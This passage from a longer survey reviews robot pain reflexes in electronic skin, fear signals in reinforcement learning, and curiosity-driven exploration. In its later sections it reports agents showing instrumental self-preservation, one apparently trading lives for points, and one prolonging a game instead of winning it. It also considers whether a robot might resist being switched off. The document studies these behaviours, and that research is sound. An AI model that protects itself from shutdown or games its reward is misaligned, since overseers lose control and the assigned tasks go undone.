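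Later researchers have made the reaction less abrupt. In *Design and Human Evaluation of Tactile Withdrawal Reflexes* (2026), a continuous "pain gain" replaces separate classes, and the arm withdraws differently depending on where it is touched. If the pressure grows or a second contact occurs during the reflex, the arm adjusts its movement.

### The 2025 electronic skin

The sensors in the Hong Kong skin generate pulses themselves, so the skin needs no virtual tissue. The team described it in *A neuromorphic robotic electronic skin with active pain and injury perception*, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS) in December 2025. "Neuromorphic" means modelled on nerves.

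Press reports disagree about who made the skin. Fox News' *Robots that feel pain react faster than humans* credits the Chinese Academy of Sciences, New Atlas' *What happens if robots learn to feel physical harm?* credits the Technical University of Munich, and Electronics For You (2026) credits City University of Hong Kong and the Southern University of Science and Technology. The best evidence points to Hong Kong. City University of Hong Kong's *Prof. YU Xinge’s Research Team Develops Neuromorphic Robotic e-skin* (2025) attributes the skin to Yu, his postdoctoral fellow Gao Yuyu and their team, and the university's publication record lists Gao as one of three joint first authors. Some of the other authors may work elsewhere.

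Under a protective top layer, each pressure sensor produces electrical pulses whose frequency rises with the pressure. The shape, size and duration of the pulses identify the sensor that sent them, so many sensors can share one channel and the location of a touch can still be determined. The thesis gives the skin's resolution as 10 millinewtons, roughly the weight of a one-gram object.

A circuit called the "pain centre" monitors the pulses. According to BGR's *Can Robots Feel Pain?*, it produces a pain signal if the pressure exceeds a threshold or stays moderately high for long enough. Suppose the circuit reacts immediately to 100 pulses per second, or to 50 pulses per second sustained for two seconds. A sharp knock producing 120 pulses per second would trigger it immediately. A door pressing steadily on the arm and producing 60 would trigger it after two seconds, and a handshake producing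 30 would not trigger it.

The skin sends ordinary touch signals to the central processor, which uses them to work out what the robot is touching, but it sends the pain signal straight to the motors. Jacobs reports in *Robots are getting neuromorphic skin that can feel pain* that an arm covered in the skin recoiled from excessive pressure during tests, while a robotic face connected to it changed its expression. New Atlas gives the reaction time as a few milliseconds.

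The team based the pain threshold on pressures that people usually find painful. This may make the robot's reactions easier for people to understand, but the robot may be damaged at different pressures. A metal forearm can withstand far more pressure than a human one, while a delicate camera housing may withstand less. If the aim is to save money on repairs, tests of the robot's own parts would be a better guide.

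Each sensor also sends a pulse every 75 to 150 seconds when nothing is touching it. If a cut destroys the sensor or its wiring, the pulses stop and the robot can detect which area has failed. This is too slow to trigger a reflex, since a cut made just after a pulse could go unnoticed for a minute or more, but it is useful for repair. The skin consists of magnetic patches, so the owner can remove a damaged one and snap in a replacement, which then registers its identity code with the robot.

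BGR reports that the skin uses about 2.5 milliwatts when idle and 5.6 milliwatts under heavy contact, compared with about 118 milliwatts for current electronic skins. That is 47 times less when idle and 21 times less under load, though BGR does not give the area of skin these figures cover. The skin saves power by sending pulses mainly when something happens, instead of reading every sensor all the time. This also leaves the central processor less data to sort through, which may matter more than the power saved, because a humanoid's motors use far more power than any of these skins.

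The Hong Kong skin senses only pressure, as Jacobs notes, although Fox News introduces it with the example of a hand on something hot. A robot wearing it could rest its hand on a stove until the skin melted. The skin can also confuse several contacts that happen at once, and so far it covers only small areas. Other devices respond to heat. *High-Reliability Thermoreceptors with Minimal Temporal and Spatial Variations Through Photo-Induced Patterning Thermoelectrics* describes a robot arm with a material that turns a temperature difference into a voltage. When the voltage is high enough, it starts a motor that makes a preset movement.

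Sensitive skin can protect a robot and also help it handle small objects. Łysoń (2026), in *Sztuczna skóra zaczyna czuć*, describes a Chinese robot hand that pulled back from a needle and used the same system to pick up a pencil lead half a millimetre thick.

Because the direct path to the motors bypasses the central processor, the reflex also can't take into account the processor's assessment of the situation. For example, when a care robot supports a patient on its forearm, the rule for lasting pressure would classify this normal load as harmful, and the robot might pull its arm away and drop the patient. People can often suppress the same reflex, such as when they carry a hot dish to the table. A robot that lifts people needs a similar override, or a higher threshold while it is lifting.

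### How far the signal resembles pain

*A Bioinspired Artificial Injury Response System Based on a Robust Polymer Memristor* defines pain as a set of "unpleasant sensory, emotional and cognitive experiences" provoked by real or perceived damage to the body. Nociception is a narrower term for detecting potentially harmful stimuli and converting them into signals. Kuehn and Haddadin make the same distinction and say that they deal only with the signals, although the title of their paper refers to robots that "feel pain".

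The table compares the Hong Kong skin with pain in people and many other animals.

| | Animal pain | Hong Kong skin |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | Pressure, heat, chemicals, internal damage | Pressure on the surface |
| Immediate reaction | Fast withdrawal | Fast withdrawal |
| Lasting moderate pressure | Becomes painful | Sets off the pain signal |
| After an injury | The injured area becomes more sensitive | The damaged area goes silent |
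| Later behaviour | The animal avoids the cause and protects the injury | No change through the skin itself |
| Feeling | Unpleasant, at least in people | No evidence of any |

The skin therefore shares the parts of pain that limit damage in the first moments, but not the heightened sensitivity that follows an injury. *Bio‐Inspired Multi‐Mode Pain‐Perceptual System (MMPPS)* describes how the human nervous system lowers its pressure threshold after an injury, so that even a light touch can hurt. This makes people careful with a sprained ankle for weeks. The Hong Kong skin can signal a cut, but it has no mechanism to make the robot treat the damaged arm more gently.

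The resemblance is also weak evidence that the robot feels anything, because the engineers copied a part of the human system that can work without feeling. People with a severed spinal cord may still pull back a leg when something sharp touches a foot they cannot feel. New Atlas reports that the skin's designers claim only to have built a functional signal that lets a robot recognise harmful force and react.

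### Metzinger's argument against artificial suffering

In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger calls for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so, because conscious machines might suffer. There is no accepted theory of which physical systems are conscious, so researchers could build a suffering machine without realising it. Software is also easy to copy, so one mistake could produce suffering on an enormous scale. Metzinger argues that this possible harm is serious enough to justify a ban even before anyone knows how likely it is.

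He also lists four conditions that a system must meet to suffer. It must be conscious, have a conscious model of itself, and have negative states that belong to that self-model. It must also be unable to recognise those states as representations, so that it experiences them as real and cannot distance itself from them.

We have no reason to think that a threshold circuit meets any of these conditions. The pain centre compares pulses with fixed limits and sends a signal to a motor. It contains no model of the robot that could be in a bad state. Kuehn and Haddadin's controller tracks the arm's joint positions, but only as numbers in a formula for torque. A washing machine tracks its drum in much the same way. If such devices were enough for suffering, smoke alarms and fuses might suffer too.

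Metzinger's proposal applies only to work that aims at consciousness or knowingly risks it, and work on a pressure switch does neither. A defender could object that nobody can prove a smoke alarm feels nothing, but a rule based on that much doubt would ban most electronics.

His argument is stronger when designers connect the signal to a larger system. New Atlas asks what would happen if a humanoid's skin fed into an AI-managed "emotional response program". A robot that kept a detailed model of itself, remembered its injuries and planned around the pain it expected would fit his description much more closely, although it might still feel nothing. Researchers have already tested language models with pain-like states, so the question of whether a system feels anything also arises for systems without skin.

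### Reflexes and later behaviour

A fixed reflex has no lasting effect on a robot's behavior. An arm that hits a shelf whenever it reaches for a box will pull back each time, and it will reach the same way on the hundredth attempt as on the first. Kuehn and Haddadin's arm stiffens after repeated contacts, but the stiffening fades once the contacts stop.

This makes the reflex inefficient but also easy to predict. It cannot lead the robot to avoid a room, a tool or a particular person, and it gives the robot no reason to stop anyone from switching it off. Engineers can test the reflex by applying different pressures for different lengths of time. These tests have to include pressures from people who mean no harm. A technician who grips the arm hard while reaching for the off switch could trigger the same withdrawal as a closing door. The arm would jerk away, possibly into the technician, but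 it would not guard the switch.

Some electronic skins learn. The University of Glasgow's *E-skin that can feel pain could create new generation of touch-sensitive robots* (2022) describes a robot hand that learns how to react, using transistors modelled on the connections between nerve cells. *A Bioinspired Perceptual Sensor for Spatiotemporal Decoding of Haptic and Pain Stimuli* describes a sensor in which pressure above 12.8 kilopascals leaves a short-term trace that affects its later output.

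*Self healable neuromorphic memtransistor elements for decentralized sensory signal processing in robotics* also links harmful contact with ordinary touch through associative learning, the process by which Pavlov's dogs learned to salivate at a signal for food. After the two have occurred together, touch can help to trigger the escape reflex, which could let an arm withdraw before damage starts. But the arm may also learn to pull away from harmless contact, such as the hand of a technician who always takes hold of it just before a painful test.

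## Fear signals: robots that learn to stay away from danger

An electronic skin reacts only after contact. A robot that can predict contact has time to slow down or take another route. Designers give robots this ability with a fear signal, a number that rises with predicted danger and steers the robot away from it. The robot usually has to learn what predicts danger, because designers can't list every ledge, puddle and swinging door it will meet.

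Trial and error is an awkward way to learn about danger, because an agent has to experience a disaster before it can learn from one. A robot that drives down a staircase may be too damaged to try again. An agent that survives can still forget what happened, because once it avoids stairs, it stops collecting experience of them and may lose the experience it already has.

This forgetting affects agents that use neural networks. A simple Q-learning agent keeps its estimates in a table, and the entry for driving forwards at the top of the stairs stays the same until the agent tries that again. A table is impractical when each situation is a camera image, so designers train a neural network, called a deep Q-network (DQN), to estimate *Q* for any situation. Each round of training adjusts the whole network to fit a sample of stored experiences. If the agent stores only its last 100,000 steps, then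 after 100,000 steps without an accident the store contains none, and nothing in the training keeps the estimate for the stairs low. A larger penalty for accidents doesn't help, because the record of the penalty is gone too.

### Intrinsic fear

In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016), Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues compare such an agent to a self-driving car that has to hit a few pedestrians periodically to remember not to. To prevent this, they added a second network, the fear model, which estimates the probability *F* that a situation will lead to disaster within *k* steps.

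After each disaster, the agent labels the last *k* situations before it as dangerous and the earlier ones as safe. It never deletes the dangerous ones, and it trains the fear model on equal numbers of each, so dangerous situations make up half of the training examples even when they have become rare.

The fear model's output lowers the value that the agent learns to expect from an action:

target = *r* + γ max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) − λ*F*(*s′*)

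This is the ordinary Q-learning target with one extra term, in which λ, the fear factor, sets how strongly the prediction counts. (The printed formula omits γ, although the ordinary target in the same paper includes it.) Suppose an action brings a reward of 1 and leads to a situation where the best future total is 10. With γ = 0.9, the action is worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. If the fear model gives a 0.3 chance of disaster and λ is 20, the target falls to

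1 + 0.9 × 10 − 20 × 0.3 = 4

A safe action worth 5 now looks better. The loss also lowers the value of earlier steps. After a step that leads to this choice, the best available total drops from 10 to 5, so the step's own value falls by 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The agent can therefore learn to turn away before it gets close to the danger.

Lipton and colleagues tested the method on small problems and old video games. In a game they designed, a player walks on a hill and earns more per step the higher it stands, but falls off if it goes too far. The right policy is to turn back near the top. An ordinary DQN learned this quickly, but as training continued it began always walking uphill and kept falling. With *k* = 5 and λ = 40, all the agents with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs.

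The second problem was to balance a pole on a moving cart. With a small *k*, some of the fear models gave a warning only in the last five moves, when it was too late to keep the pole from falling. In the more successful runs, the model often gave values between 0.1 and 0.5, which distinguished slightly risky positions from hopeless ones. The experimenters settled on *k* = 20. They also trained an ordinary DQN more often on its past disasters, without a fear model, but it did no better than the plain version. The benefit seems to have come from marking the moves before a disaster as dangerous, not only from repeated training on the disaster itself.

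Lipton and colleagues counted each lost life in the Atari games as a disaster. The fear model raised the score in Asteroids and reduced the number of lives lost. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, an ordinary DQN never scored in the time allowed, while the agent with fear learned to cross. In Seaquest the score rose, but the agent lost lives about as often as before. The researchers suspect it had found a way to trade lives for points. The formula allows this because fear is one term in a sum, as the machine's own safety was in Fisher's weighted costs, and a large enough reward can outweigh it.

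A fear signal could also make an agent too cautious to do its job. Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on how much reward an agent can lose this way. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a share ε of its time in danger zones, an accurate fear model lowers the average reward per step by no more than λε. With λ = 40 and ε = 0.001, the loss is at most 0.04. With ε = 0.05, the limit is 2, which is uninformative because the average reward per step can't exceed 1.

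The researchers use a robot barber to show when this matters. The closest shave stops just short of a cut, so a good barber constantly works close to danger. A strong fear factor would make the robot stop early and leave stubble.

Intrinsic fear deals with forgetting, but the agent still has to go through disasters to train the fear model. This is harmless in a video game, but with an expensive robot, somebody has to provide the warnings another way, or the robot has to practise in simulation.

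### A controller with an artificial amygdala

Many robots already have software that plans safe movements, and a fear signal can adjust that planning. Usai and Rizzo (2025) built a navigation controller that works this way, described in *A Neuro-Inspired Control Architecture to Enhance Robot Self-Preservation and Adaptation*. Usai chose fear because it is "closely related to self-preservation and rapid responses to danger" (quoted in GovTech's *Do robots experience fear?*).

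Usai and Rizzo modeled the design on the "low road", one of two routes by which the brain handles threats, according to a theory in neuroscience. In this route, raw sensory information reaches the amygdala, a structure involved in fear, and produces a fast defensive reaction. The other route, the "high road", goes through the prefrontal cortex, which brings in experience and planning.

| Part of the brain | Part of the controller | Job |
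|---|---|---|
| Thalamus | Nonlinear filter | Processes incoming signals |
| Amygdala | Soft Actor-Critic agent, a type of reinforcement learner | Adjusts the robot's priorities |
| Brainstem and cerebellum | Nonlinear model predictive controller | Chooses the movement |

A model predictive controller uses a mathematical model of the robot to predict where different movements would take it over the next few moments. It picks the sequence of movements with the lowest total penalty within the robot's limits, carries out the first part, and recalculates. In a standard controller, the designer sets the weight of each penalty in advance. According to Politecnico di Torino's *Robots that learn to fear for better risk assessment* (2025), the learned part of the new controller changes these weights as the robot moves, using raw data from its surroundings.

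This can change the robot's route. Suppose it can take a 10-metre path that passes half a metre from a hazard, or a 13-metre path that stays 3 metres away. Each path's cost is its length plus *w*/*d*, where *d* is its distance from the hazard.

| Weight on danger (*w*) | Cost of short path | Cost of long path | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 + 2 = 12 | 13 + 0.33 = 13.33 | Short path |
| 4 | 10 + 8 = 18 | 13 + 1.33 = 14.33 | Long path |

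A controller with a fixed weight *w* treats a cardboard box and a moving forklift alike, while one that raises *w* for the forklift can pass close to the box and give the forklift plenty of room. The learned part only sets priorities, and the predictive controller still chooses the movement, so the robot can stay within its speed and steering limits even if it misjudges a danger.

Usai and Rizzo simulated the robot among fixed and moving obstacles that carried different levels of risk. They compared their controller with standard predictive controllers and with artificial potential fields, in which the goal attracts the robot and obstacles repel it. They report that their controller adapted better, handled new conditions better and needed less computation.

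In one scenario with moving hazards, the new robot stayed about 3.1 metres from the dangerous objects, whereas the two conventional robots came as close as 30 and 80 centimetres. Distance alone is a poor measure of good judgement, because a designer could make a conventional robot keep 3 metres away from everything by raising one number, and it would then be unable to use a corridor 3 metres wide. The new robot also followed a smoother path in tests that mixed dangerous and harmless obstacles, which is a more useful result. All the tests took place in simulation, where the robot's sensors and the obstacles' behaviour are simpler than in a warehouse.

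Usai describes the low road as very reactive and best suited to quick, short-term decisions. A robot that only reacts could avoid one hazard after another and reach a dead end. The team is now working on a high road that would compare different scenarios before the robot acts, and is considering using language models for it.

### Predicting what other drivers will do

A related problem is that two situations can look the same but differ in danger. *Brain-SAD* (Rong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a car driving straight ahead with another vehicle nearby. The car can continue as it is if the other driver also means to go straight, but it has to react if the other driver is about to turn across the road, even though the two vehicles may be in the same positions in both cases.

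Rong and colleagues use this example to criticise driving systems with fixed safety constraints, which tend to choose similar actions in both cases. They also criticise FNI-RL, an earlier system in which one agent learns to drive while keeping its total fear within a limit, and an adversary learns to disturb it in ways that raise that fear. They object that the fear level depends only on the present situation, not on the action the car is about to take.

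Their own system records the distance, direction, speed and heading of each nearby vehicle, simulates several steps of what might happen next, and derives the fear signal from that forecast. When the signal is weak, a long-term policy drives the car and treats expected fear as a cost. When it is strong, a short-term policy takes over to handle emergencies such as sudden braking. This policy allows only actions that keep the car outside the area risky neighbours could reach, and the permitted area shrinks as the threat grows.

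The arrangement resembles the humanoid systems that don't interfere with walking until a fall is imminent, then switch to a landing policy. Rong and colleagues report that their system completed more trips than existing methods, in less time, and recovered faster after collisions. But the fear signal depends on the accuracy of the forecast. If the simulation predicts that a driver will stay in lane, the signal stays low until that driver turns.

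### Learning fear by association and example

Associative learning, which some electronic skins use, can also warn a robot before contact. In *Neurocomputational Mechanisms for Adaptive Self-Preservative Robot Behaviour*, Navarro-Guerrero used a model of Pavlovian conditioning to anticipate pain signals based on sounds. If a certain noise regularly comes before a collision, the robot can prepare when it hears that noise.

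*Ortus* (2020) reports a similar test with a simulated creature that breathes. A rise in carbon dioxide activates its fear signal. The experimenters presented water four times and stopped its breathing each time, so that water and fear occurred together. They then waited 200 time steps for the activity to fade. When they presented water again without stopping its breathing, the fear signal rose clearly, whereas it had hardly moved in an untrained creature.

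The creature learned to fear the water, even though the experimenters were the ones who stopped its breathing. A robot arm might make the same mistake and learn to pull away from a technician's hand.

These methods still need some pain to start the learning. People avoid many dangers that have never hurt them, because parents and friends have warned them. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) tried to give an agent this kind of warning.

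Sanchez and colleagues used Sidewalk, a simulated 3D street in which the agent has to walk along a pavement to a goal. If it steps into the road, the episode ends without a penalty. They treat this as a model of death, which also gives no feedback to the one who dies. An agent rewarded only at the goal gets zero for both walking into the road and wandering until time runs out, so it has no reason to prefer one to the other.

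The warnings were 38 short sequences in which an agent approached the road over three actions. A network with a memory learned to distinguish these from another 38 sequences in which the agent did something else. While the new agent explores, the network compares the agent's last three views with the stored sequences and estimates how likely it is that the agent is repeating the dangerous behaviour. If the estimate passes a threshold, the agent receives a negative intrinsic reward.

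If walking beside the road gives an estimate of 0.4 and walking straight at it gives 0.97, a threshold of 0.25 results in punishment for both, while one of 0.95 results in punishment only for the second. The experimenters tried a range of thresholds and an older method that compares single images instead of sequences. Each episode lasted at most 150 steps.

| Agent | Average episode length | Average fear penalty per episode |
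|---|---|---|
| No fear | 115 steps | 0 |
| Fear from single images | 61 steps | −29.6 |
| Fear from sequences, threshold 0.25 | 129 steps | −6.2 |
| Fear from sequences, threshold 0.60 | 135 steps | −3.6 |
| Fear from sequences, threshold 0.95 | 108 steps | −9.5 |

The agent with fear from single images died sooner than the agent with no fear. Its fear signal never switched off, so it received a penalty of about 0.49 per step wherever it went. At that rate, the penalty totals about 73 for surviving 150 steps but about 10 for walking into the road after 20, so the agent lost less by dying early. A fear signal meant to protect a machine can therefore lead it to destroy itself if there is no safe place where the signal falls to zero.

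Fear from sequences avoided this problem. At thresholds of 0.25 and 0.60, episodes lasted 14 to 20 steps longer than without fear, but the agent hardly ever reached the goal, so the extra steps mostly came from later deaths or more episodes that ran out of time. At 0.95, episodes were slightly shorter than without fear, but the agent reached the goal more often than at the lower thresholds. The agent without fear never reached it. The results don't support the abstract's description of an agent that can "solve" such environments. The average reward for reaching the goal was at most 0.001 in every version, and the highest value in any version was 0.082. Earlier methods that begin with a known good policy averaged 0.769.

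Sanchez and colleagues compare the low threshold with generalised anxiety disorder. Some studies suggest that people with this disorder store irrelevant details of a frightening event and later react to those details as if they were dangerous. A low threshold similarly lets a weak resemblance set off the penalty. The comparison is reasonable for this one feature, though it would be stronger if the lowest threshold had clearly produced the most avoidance. According to one passage, the lowest threshold gave the longest episodes, but in the table a threshold of 0.60 did. The two differ by only 7 steps, and results varied by about 10 steps between runs, so their order is uncertain.

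The experimenters warn against using the method in critical infrastructure, where a badly set threshold could create unexpected risks. They also note that nobody specifies which features of the examples the network learns to associate with danger. If most of the dangerous examples happened to include people from one group, a robot might learn to avoid those people.

### Fear that outlasts its cause

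In the tests so far, the hazards did not change. The hill always had an edge, and the road was always fatal. In a real building, someone may put a gate at the top of the stairs or mop up a puddle, and a robot that avoids the place will not learn that it has become safer.

Suppose a robot once had trouble in a corridor and now assigns it a penalty of 9. The corridor has since become safe, and its true penalty is 1. A detour has a penalty of 3. If each visit moved the robot's estimate halfway to the true value, the estimate would fall from 9 to 5, then to 3, then to 2, and after three visits the robot would prefer the corridor. But the robot always chooses the route with the lower estimated penalty, so it takes the detour, never enters the corridor, and keeps its estimate at 9.

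Intrinsic fear could have this problem because the fear model never loses its dangerous examples, which is also what made it useful. It would still give a high *F* at the top of the stairs after the gate was installed. Safe visits would add new examples and bring *F* down, but the fear penalty discourages those visits. Random exploration might occasionally bring the agent back, though designers often reduce or remove it once a robot is in use.

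In *The Irrational Machine*, Howard (2025) calls this kind of behaviour "neurosis", meaning that it follows from the machine's internal logic but looks wasteful or self-defeating to an observer who knows the facts. He describes fourteen patterns in a robot that plans routes across a grid, four of which concern danger or caution most directly.

| Pattern | What the robot does | Howard's remedy |
|---|---|---|
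| Perseveration loop | Moves back and forth between the same few squares | Penalise undoing the last move |
| Policy oscillation | Switches between a short risky route and a long safe one as its concern about risk rises and fades | Use separate thresholds for switching over and switching back |
| Belief incoherence | Wavers because its short-range and long-range planners judge the risk differently | Combine the two by confidence, then follow the result for several steps |
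| Exploration paralysis | Stays in the area it has mapped although its goal lies outside | Reward it for new information and make it take a safe step after a set wait |

Howard shows how a robot that always moves to the neighbouring square with the least fear can get stuck in a loop. The robot starts on square A, which has a fear value of 0.1 and neighbours with values of 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9. It moves to square B, the one with 0.3. B's other neighbours both have 0.4, so the robot returns to A and repeats the loop forever. Howard suggests adding a small penalty for going back. In this example, the penalty must be more than 0.3 so that A's value plus the penalty exceeds 0.4.

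The separate thresholds work like the full-recovery rule in Gadanho's robot. For example, the robot might switch to the safe route when its weight on risk rises above 0.6 and switch back only when that weight falls below 0.4, so small changes around 0.5 don't make it switch routes.

Howard presents results from only one type of simulation, of a phobia. An agent looks for food on a 10-by-10 grid, where rocks force it to make long journeys. When its hunger moves too far from a set point, it plans a route to food. It can see all the food but cannot tell which pieces are poisonous. Eating poison, or finding little or no food, leaves a trail of bad memories on the map, and the planner adds these to the penalty for crossing those squares. Eaten food disappears and new food appears elsewhere at random, but the bad memory remains even after the poison is gone.

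In one recorded case, the agent chose food five moves away over food four moves away. Bad memories along the longer route added 2.76 to its five moves, for a total penalty of 7.76. The shorter route had more bad memories on it. If they counted at the same rate, its penalty would have been about 8.0, so the longer route's was slightly lower.

The other case is less clear. The agent took 12 moves to reach food that was 10 moves away by the direct route. By the same calculation, where lower is better, the direct route scores about 19.4 and the detour 20.2, so the agent should have chosen the direct route. The planner may weigh memories in some way that isn't recorded in the log.

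The simulation therefore gives some evidence that a remembered danger can lengthen a robot's route after the danger has gone. The detours in the two cases were one and two moves, much shorter than the "long detours" described in the abstract. Two snapshots also can't show how long the avoidance lasted. Howard says this simple set-up is too predictable to provoke all the other patterns, so for now the support for them is plausible arguments and diagrams. Some have happened elsewhere, however. The rover that turned back and forth in front of a drone showed something very like policy oscillation.

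His remedies are also untested. He expects that fixing each pattern separately will leave larger faults, such as a robot that reaches an injured person late because of many small hesitations, or one that responds to an order to proceed by planning another detour. To find these faults, he proposes a program that generates difficult maps and disturbances, keeps the ones that produce the longest delays, the slowest obedience and the most wasted energy, and makes new variations of them. Engineers could then place a layer of readable rules between the robot's policy and its motors, and later train the policy to follow those rules by itself. They would accept a repair only if removing it brought the fault back. Most of this process is ordinary stress testing, though Howard compares it to psychoanalysis.

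The simplest remedy for a phobia would be to let bad memories fade. In the corridor example, the memory adds 8 to the true cost. If that amount halved every ten trips, it would fall to 2 after twenty, and the robot would soon try the corridor again. But memories of real dangers would fade at the same rate, and the robot would have to revisit each one from time to time, which is the problem intrinsic fear was meant to solve. As an example of too little memory, Howard describes a drive in the Czech Republic during which his satellite navigation kept sending him back to a closed motorway.

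Whether a robot should recheck a place it has learned to avoid depends on how much it could save. Suppose a delivery robot avoids an alley where it once got stuck, and the detour costs 50p per trip. There is a 10 per cent chance that the hazard is still there, in which case a visit will cost £500, so checking has an expected cost of £50. If the robot has 200 trips left, a clear alley would save £100. The chance of that is 90 per cent, so the expected saving is £90 and the robot should check. If it has only 50 trips left, the expected saving is £22.50, so it should keep avoiding the alley even though the alley is probably safe. It can therefore be sensible for a robot to keep avoiding a place after the danger has gone, even if this looks neurotic to an observer.

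A person can often resolve this more easily by checking the alley and, if it is safe, deleting the robot's memory of danger there. In Sanchez and colleagues' system, an operator might do this by adding examples of safe behaviour at the old danger spot, though the researchers did not test this. If nobody is available to check, the robot needs a reason to visit places it would otherwise avoid. One way to give it a reason is to reward it for learning something new.

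## Curiosity: agents rewarded for finding something new

Designers mainly add curiosity for tasks in which success is rare. In a maze from the video game Doom, for example, an agent has to find a vest in one of nine rooms. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the vest and nothing before then. The shortest route from the farthest room takes about 350 steps, so an agent that starts there with random moves will almost never reach the vest.

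An agent that learns only from rewards can't learn anything until it finds one. If all of a Q-learning agent's estimates start at zero and every reward so far has been zero, every correction is also zero, so the agent is still choosing its actions aimlessly after a thousand attempts.

Oudeyer (2018) adds in *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that rewards can be deceptive. A vacuum cleaner rewarded for collecting dust might keep cleaning the mat by its dock and never find the much dustier room next door.

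A curious agent gets a second, intrinsic reward for meeting something new:

total reward = task reward + β × curiosity reward

The weight β sets how much novelty counts. Most of the research is about how to measure novelty.

### From surprise to learned features

The German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber gave a learning agent a "world model", a component that predicts what the agent will sense after each action. The agent received a reward whenever the prediction was wrong, so it looked for situations that the model predicted badly. As the agent gained experience there, the model improved and the reward shrank, so the agent got "bored" and moved on. Schmidhuber (2010) dates this version to 1990.

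Suppose a robot presses a button that always turns on a lamp. It first predicts a brightness of 0, but the true value is 1. After each press, it moves its prediction halfway to the true value. The curiosity reward is the square of the error. The last column shows the average reward for watching a pixel on a screen that turns black (0) or white (1) at random. The robot's best prediction for the pixel is 0.5, so its squared error is always 0.25.

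| Press | Prediction for the lamp | Reward from the lamp | Reward from the random pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.02 | 0.25 |

The lamp stops earning much reward after a few presses, but the pixel keeps earning it forever. Schmidhuber (1991) recognised this problem in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* and proposed rewarding improvement in predictions instead of errors. The first press cuts the lamp's squared error from 1 to 0.25, which would earn 0.75, and the next two presses would earn 0.19 and 0.05. The pixel would earn nothing, because its error never falls.

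Schmidhuber tested this in a simulated world with 100 states that reacted partly at random. On the predictable reactions, the model's error fell up to ten times faster than when the agent explored at random.

Improvement in prediction is harder to measure when each situation is a camera image. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues knew of no practical way to measure it, so in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) they went back to rewarding prediction errors and tried to make the agent ignore irrelevant ones. Otherwise, a curious robot might indefinitely watch leaves blowing in the wind because it can't predict where each leaf will be.

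Their agent calculates its curiosity reward in four steps:

1. A network reduces each view to a list of 288 numbers, called features.
2. A second network compares the features before and after an action and guesses which action the agent took. Training on this guess favours features that reveal the effects of the agent's actions. It gives the first network no reason to keep track of the leaves.
3. A third network predicts the next features from the current features and the chosen action.
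4. The agent compares this prediction with the features it actually gets.

The reward is

*r* = (η/2) × ‖predicted features − actual features‖²

The double bars with the small 2 mean that the agent squares the difference between each pair of numbers and adds the results. η is a scaling factor. If η = 2 and the agent predicts (0.2, 0.5) for two features whose actual values are (0.6, 0.2), the reward is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25.

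In the Doom maze, Pathak and colleagues first placed the agent 270 steps from the vest. It learned to reach the vest in every run with curiosity and in none without it. From 350 steps away, the curious agent achieved a perfect score in 66 per cent of runs, presumably two out of three. An agent that predicted raw pixels instead of features never succeeded from that distance. It also did poorly from the shorter distance when white noise filled 40 per cent of its view, but the noise did not hinder the agent that used learned features.

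### Agents that stay alive to see more

Pathak and colleagues also trained an agent to play Super Mario Bros. with no reward except curiosity. It got through about 30 per cent of the first level and learned to kill or dodge enemies, although it received no reward for surviving. They suggest that if an agent dies early, it sees only a small part of the game, and that part soon stops being new.

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues then tested agents driven only by curiosity in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games. They used the games' scores to measure performance but never as a reward. An agent with features like Pathak's still scored higher than random play in 75 per cent of the Atari games.

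The experimenters also removed the signal that marks the end of a game. In ordinary training, no reward follows that signal, so an agent collecting positive rewards has a reason to survive, whatever the rewards are for. In Breakout, a reward of 1 for every step alive is enough to produce a high score. Negative rewards have the opposite effect, as with Sanchez and colleagues' frightened agent, which lost less reward by walking into the road early. Without the signal, death takes the agent to the start of the next game, where it can keep collecting curiosity rewards, so death is "to be avoided only if it is boring".

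Even so, Burda and colleagues found that "the agent avoids dying in the games". They explain that dying sends it back to the beginning, which it has seen many times and can predict well. They say this about the games in general but give details only for Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks and each hit removes one. As bricks disappear, the pattern becomes more complicated and harder to predict. When the player runs out of lives, the familiar full wall returns.

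A rough calculation shows how much curiosity reward an agent could lose by dying. Suppose it earns 0.5 per step when the wall is half broken and 0.02 when the wall is full, and that after dying it faces a full wall and needs 100 steps to break it down again. With a discount factor of 0.99, a constant reward over 100 steps is worth about 63 times the reward for one step. The agent therefore loses about 63 × 0.48, or 30, by dying, although its designers set no penalty for death.

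This is instrumental self-preservation, since the agents protected themselves only because survival led to more novelty. The case is striking because the experimenters had deliberately removed the usual reason to survive. But they based their explanation on how the agents played, and did not test it by changing what happened after a death. A good test would restart the agent in an unfamiliar level after each death. If the agent avoids death because restarting in a familiar place is boring, it should stop avoiding death under these conditions, and might even seek it.

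An agent that stays alive to find novelty can also fail to finish its task. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards* describes a curious agent that played Pong against the game's computer player and tried to prolong the game instead of winning it. When a curious agent controlled both paddles, the rallies lasted so long that the game software malfunctioned and began to flash random background colours. An overly curious delivery robot might similarly take a longer route because the trip ends when it hands over the parcel.

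### The noisy television

An agent rewarded for prediction errors can get stuck in front of a television that shows random noise, just as the robot in the lamp example would keep watching the random pixel. Burda and colleagues tested this in a maze with nine rooms and a reward only at the goal. An agent without curiosity never found the goal, while curious agents typically learned to reach it every time. They then added a television and an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents still learned to reach the goal reliably after much longer training.

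Pathak's features give little protection here because the agent causes the noise. They filter out changes unrelated to the agent's actions, such as leaves moving in the wind, but the agent's own action changes the channel.

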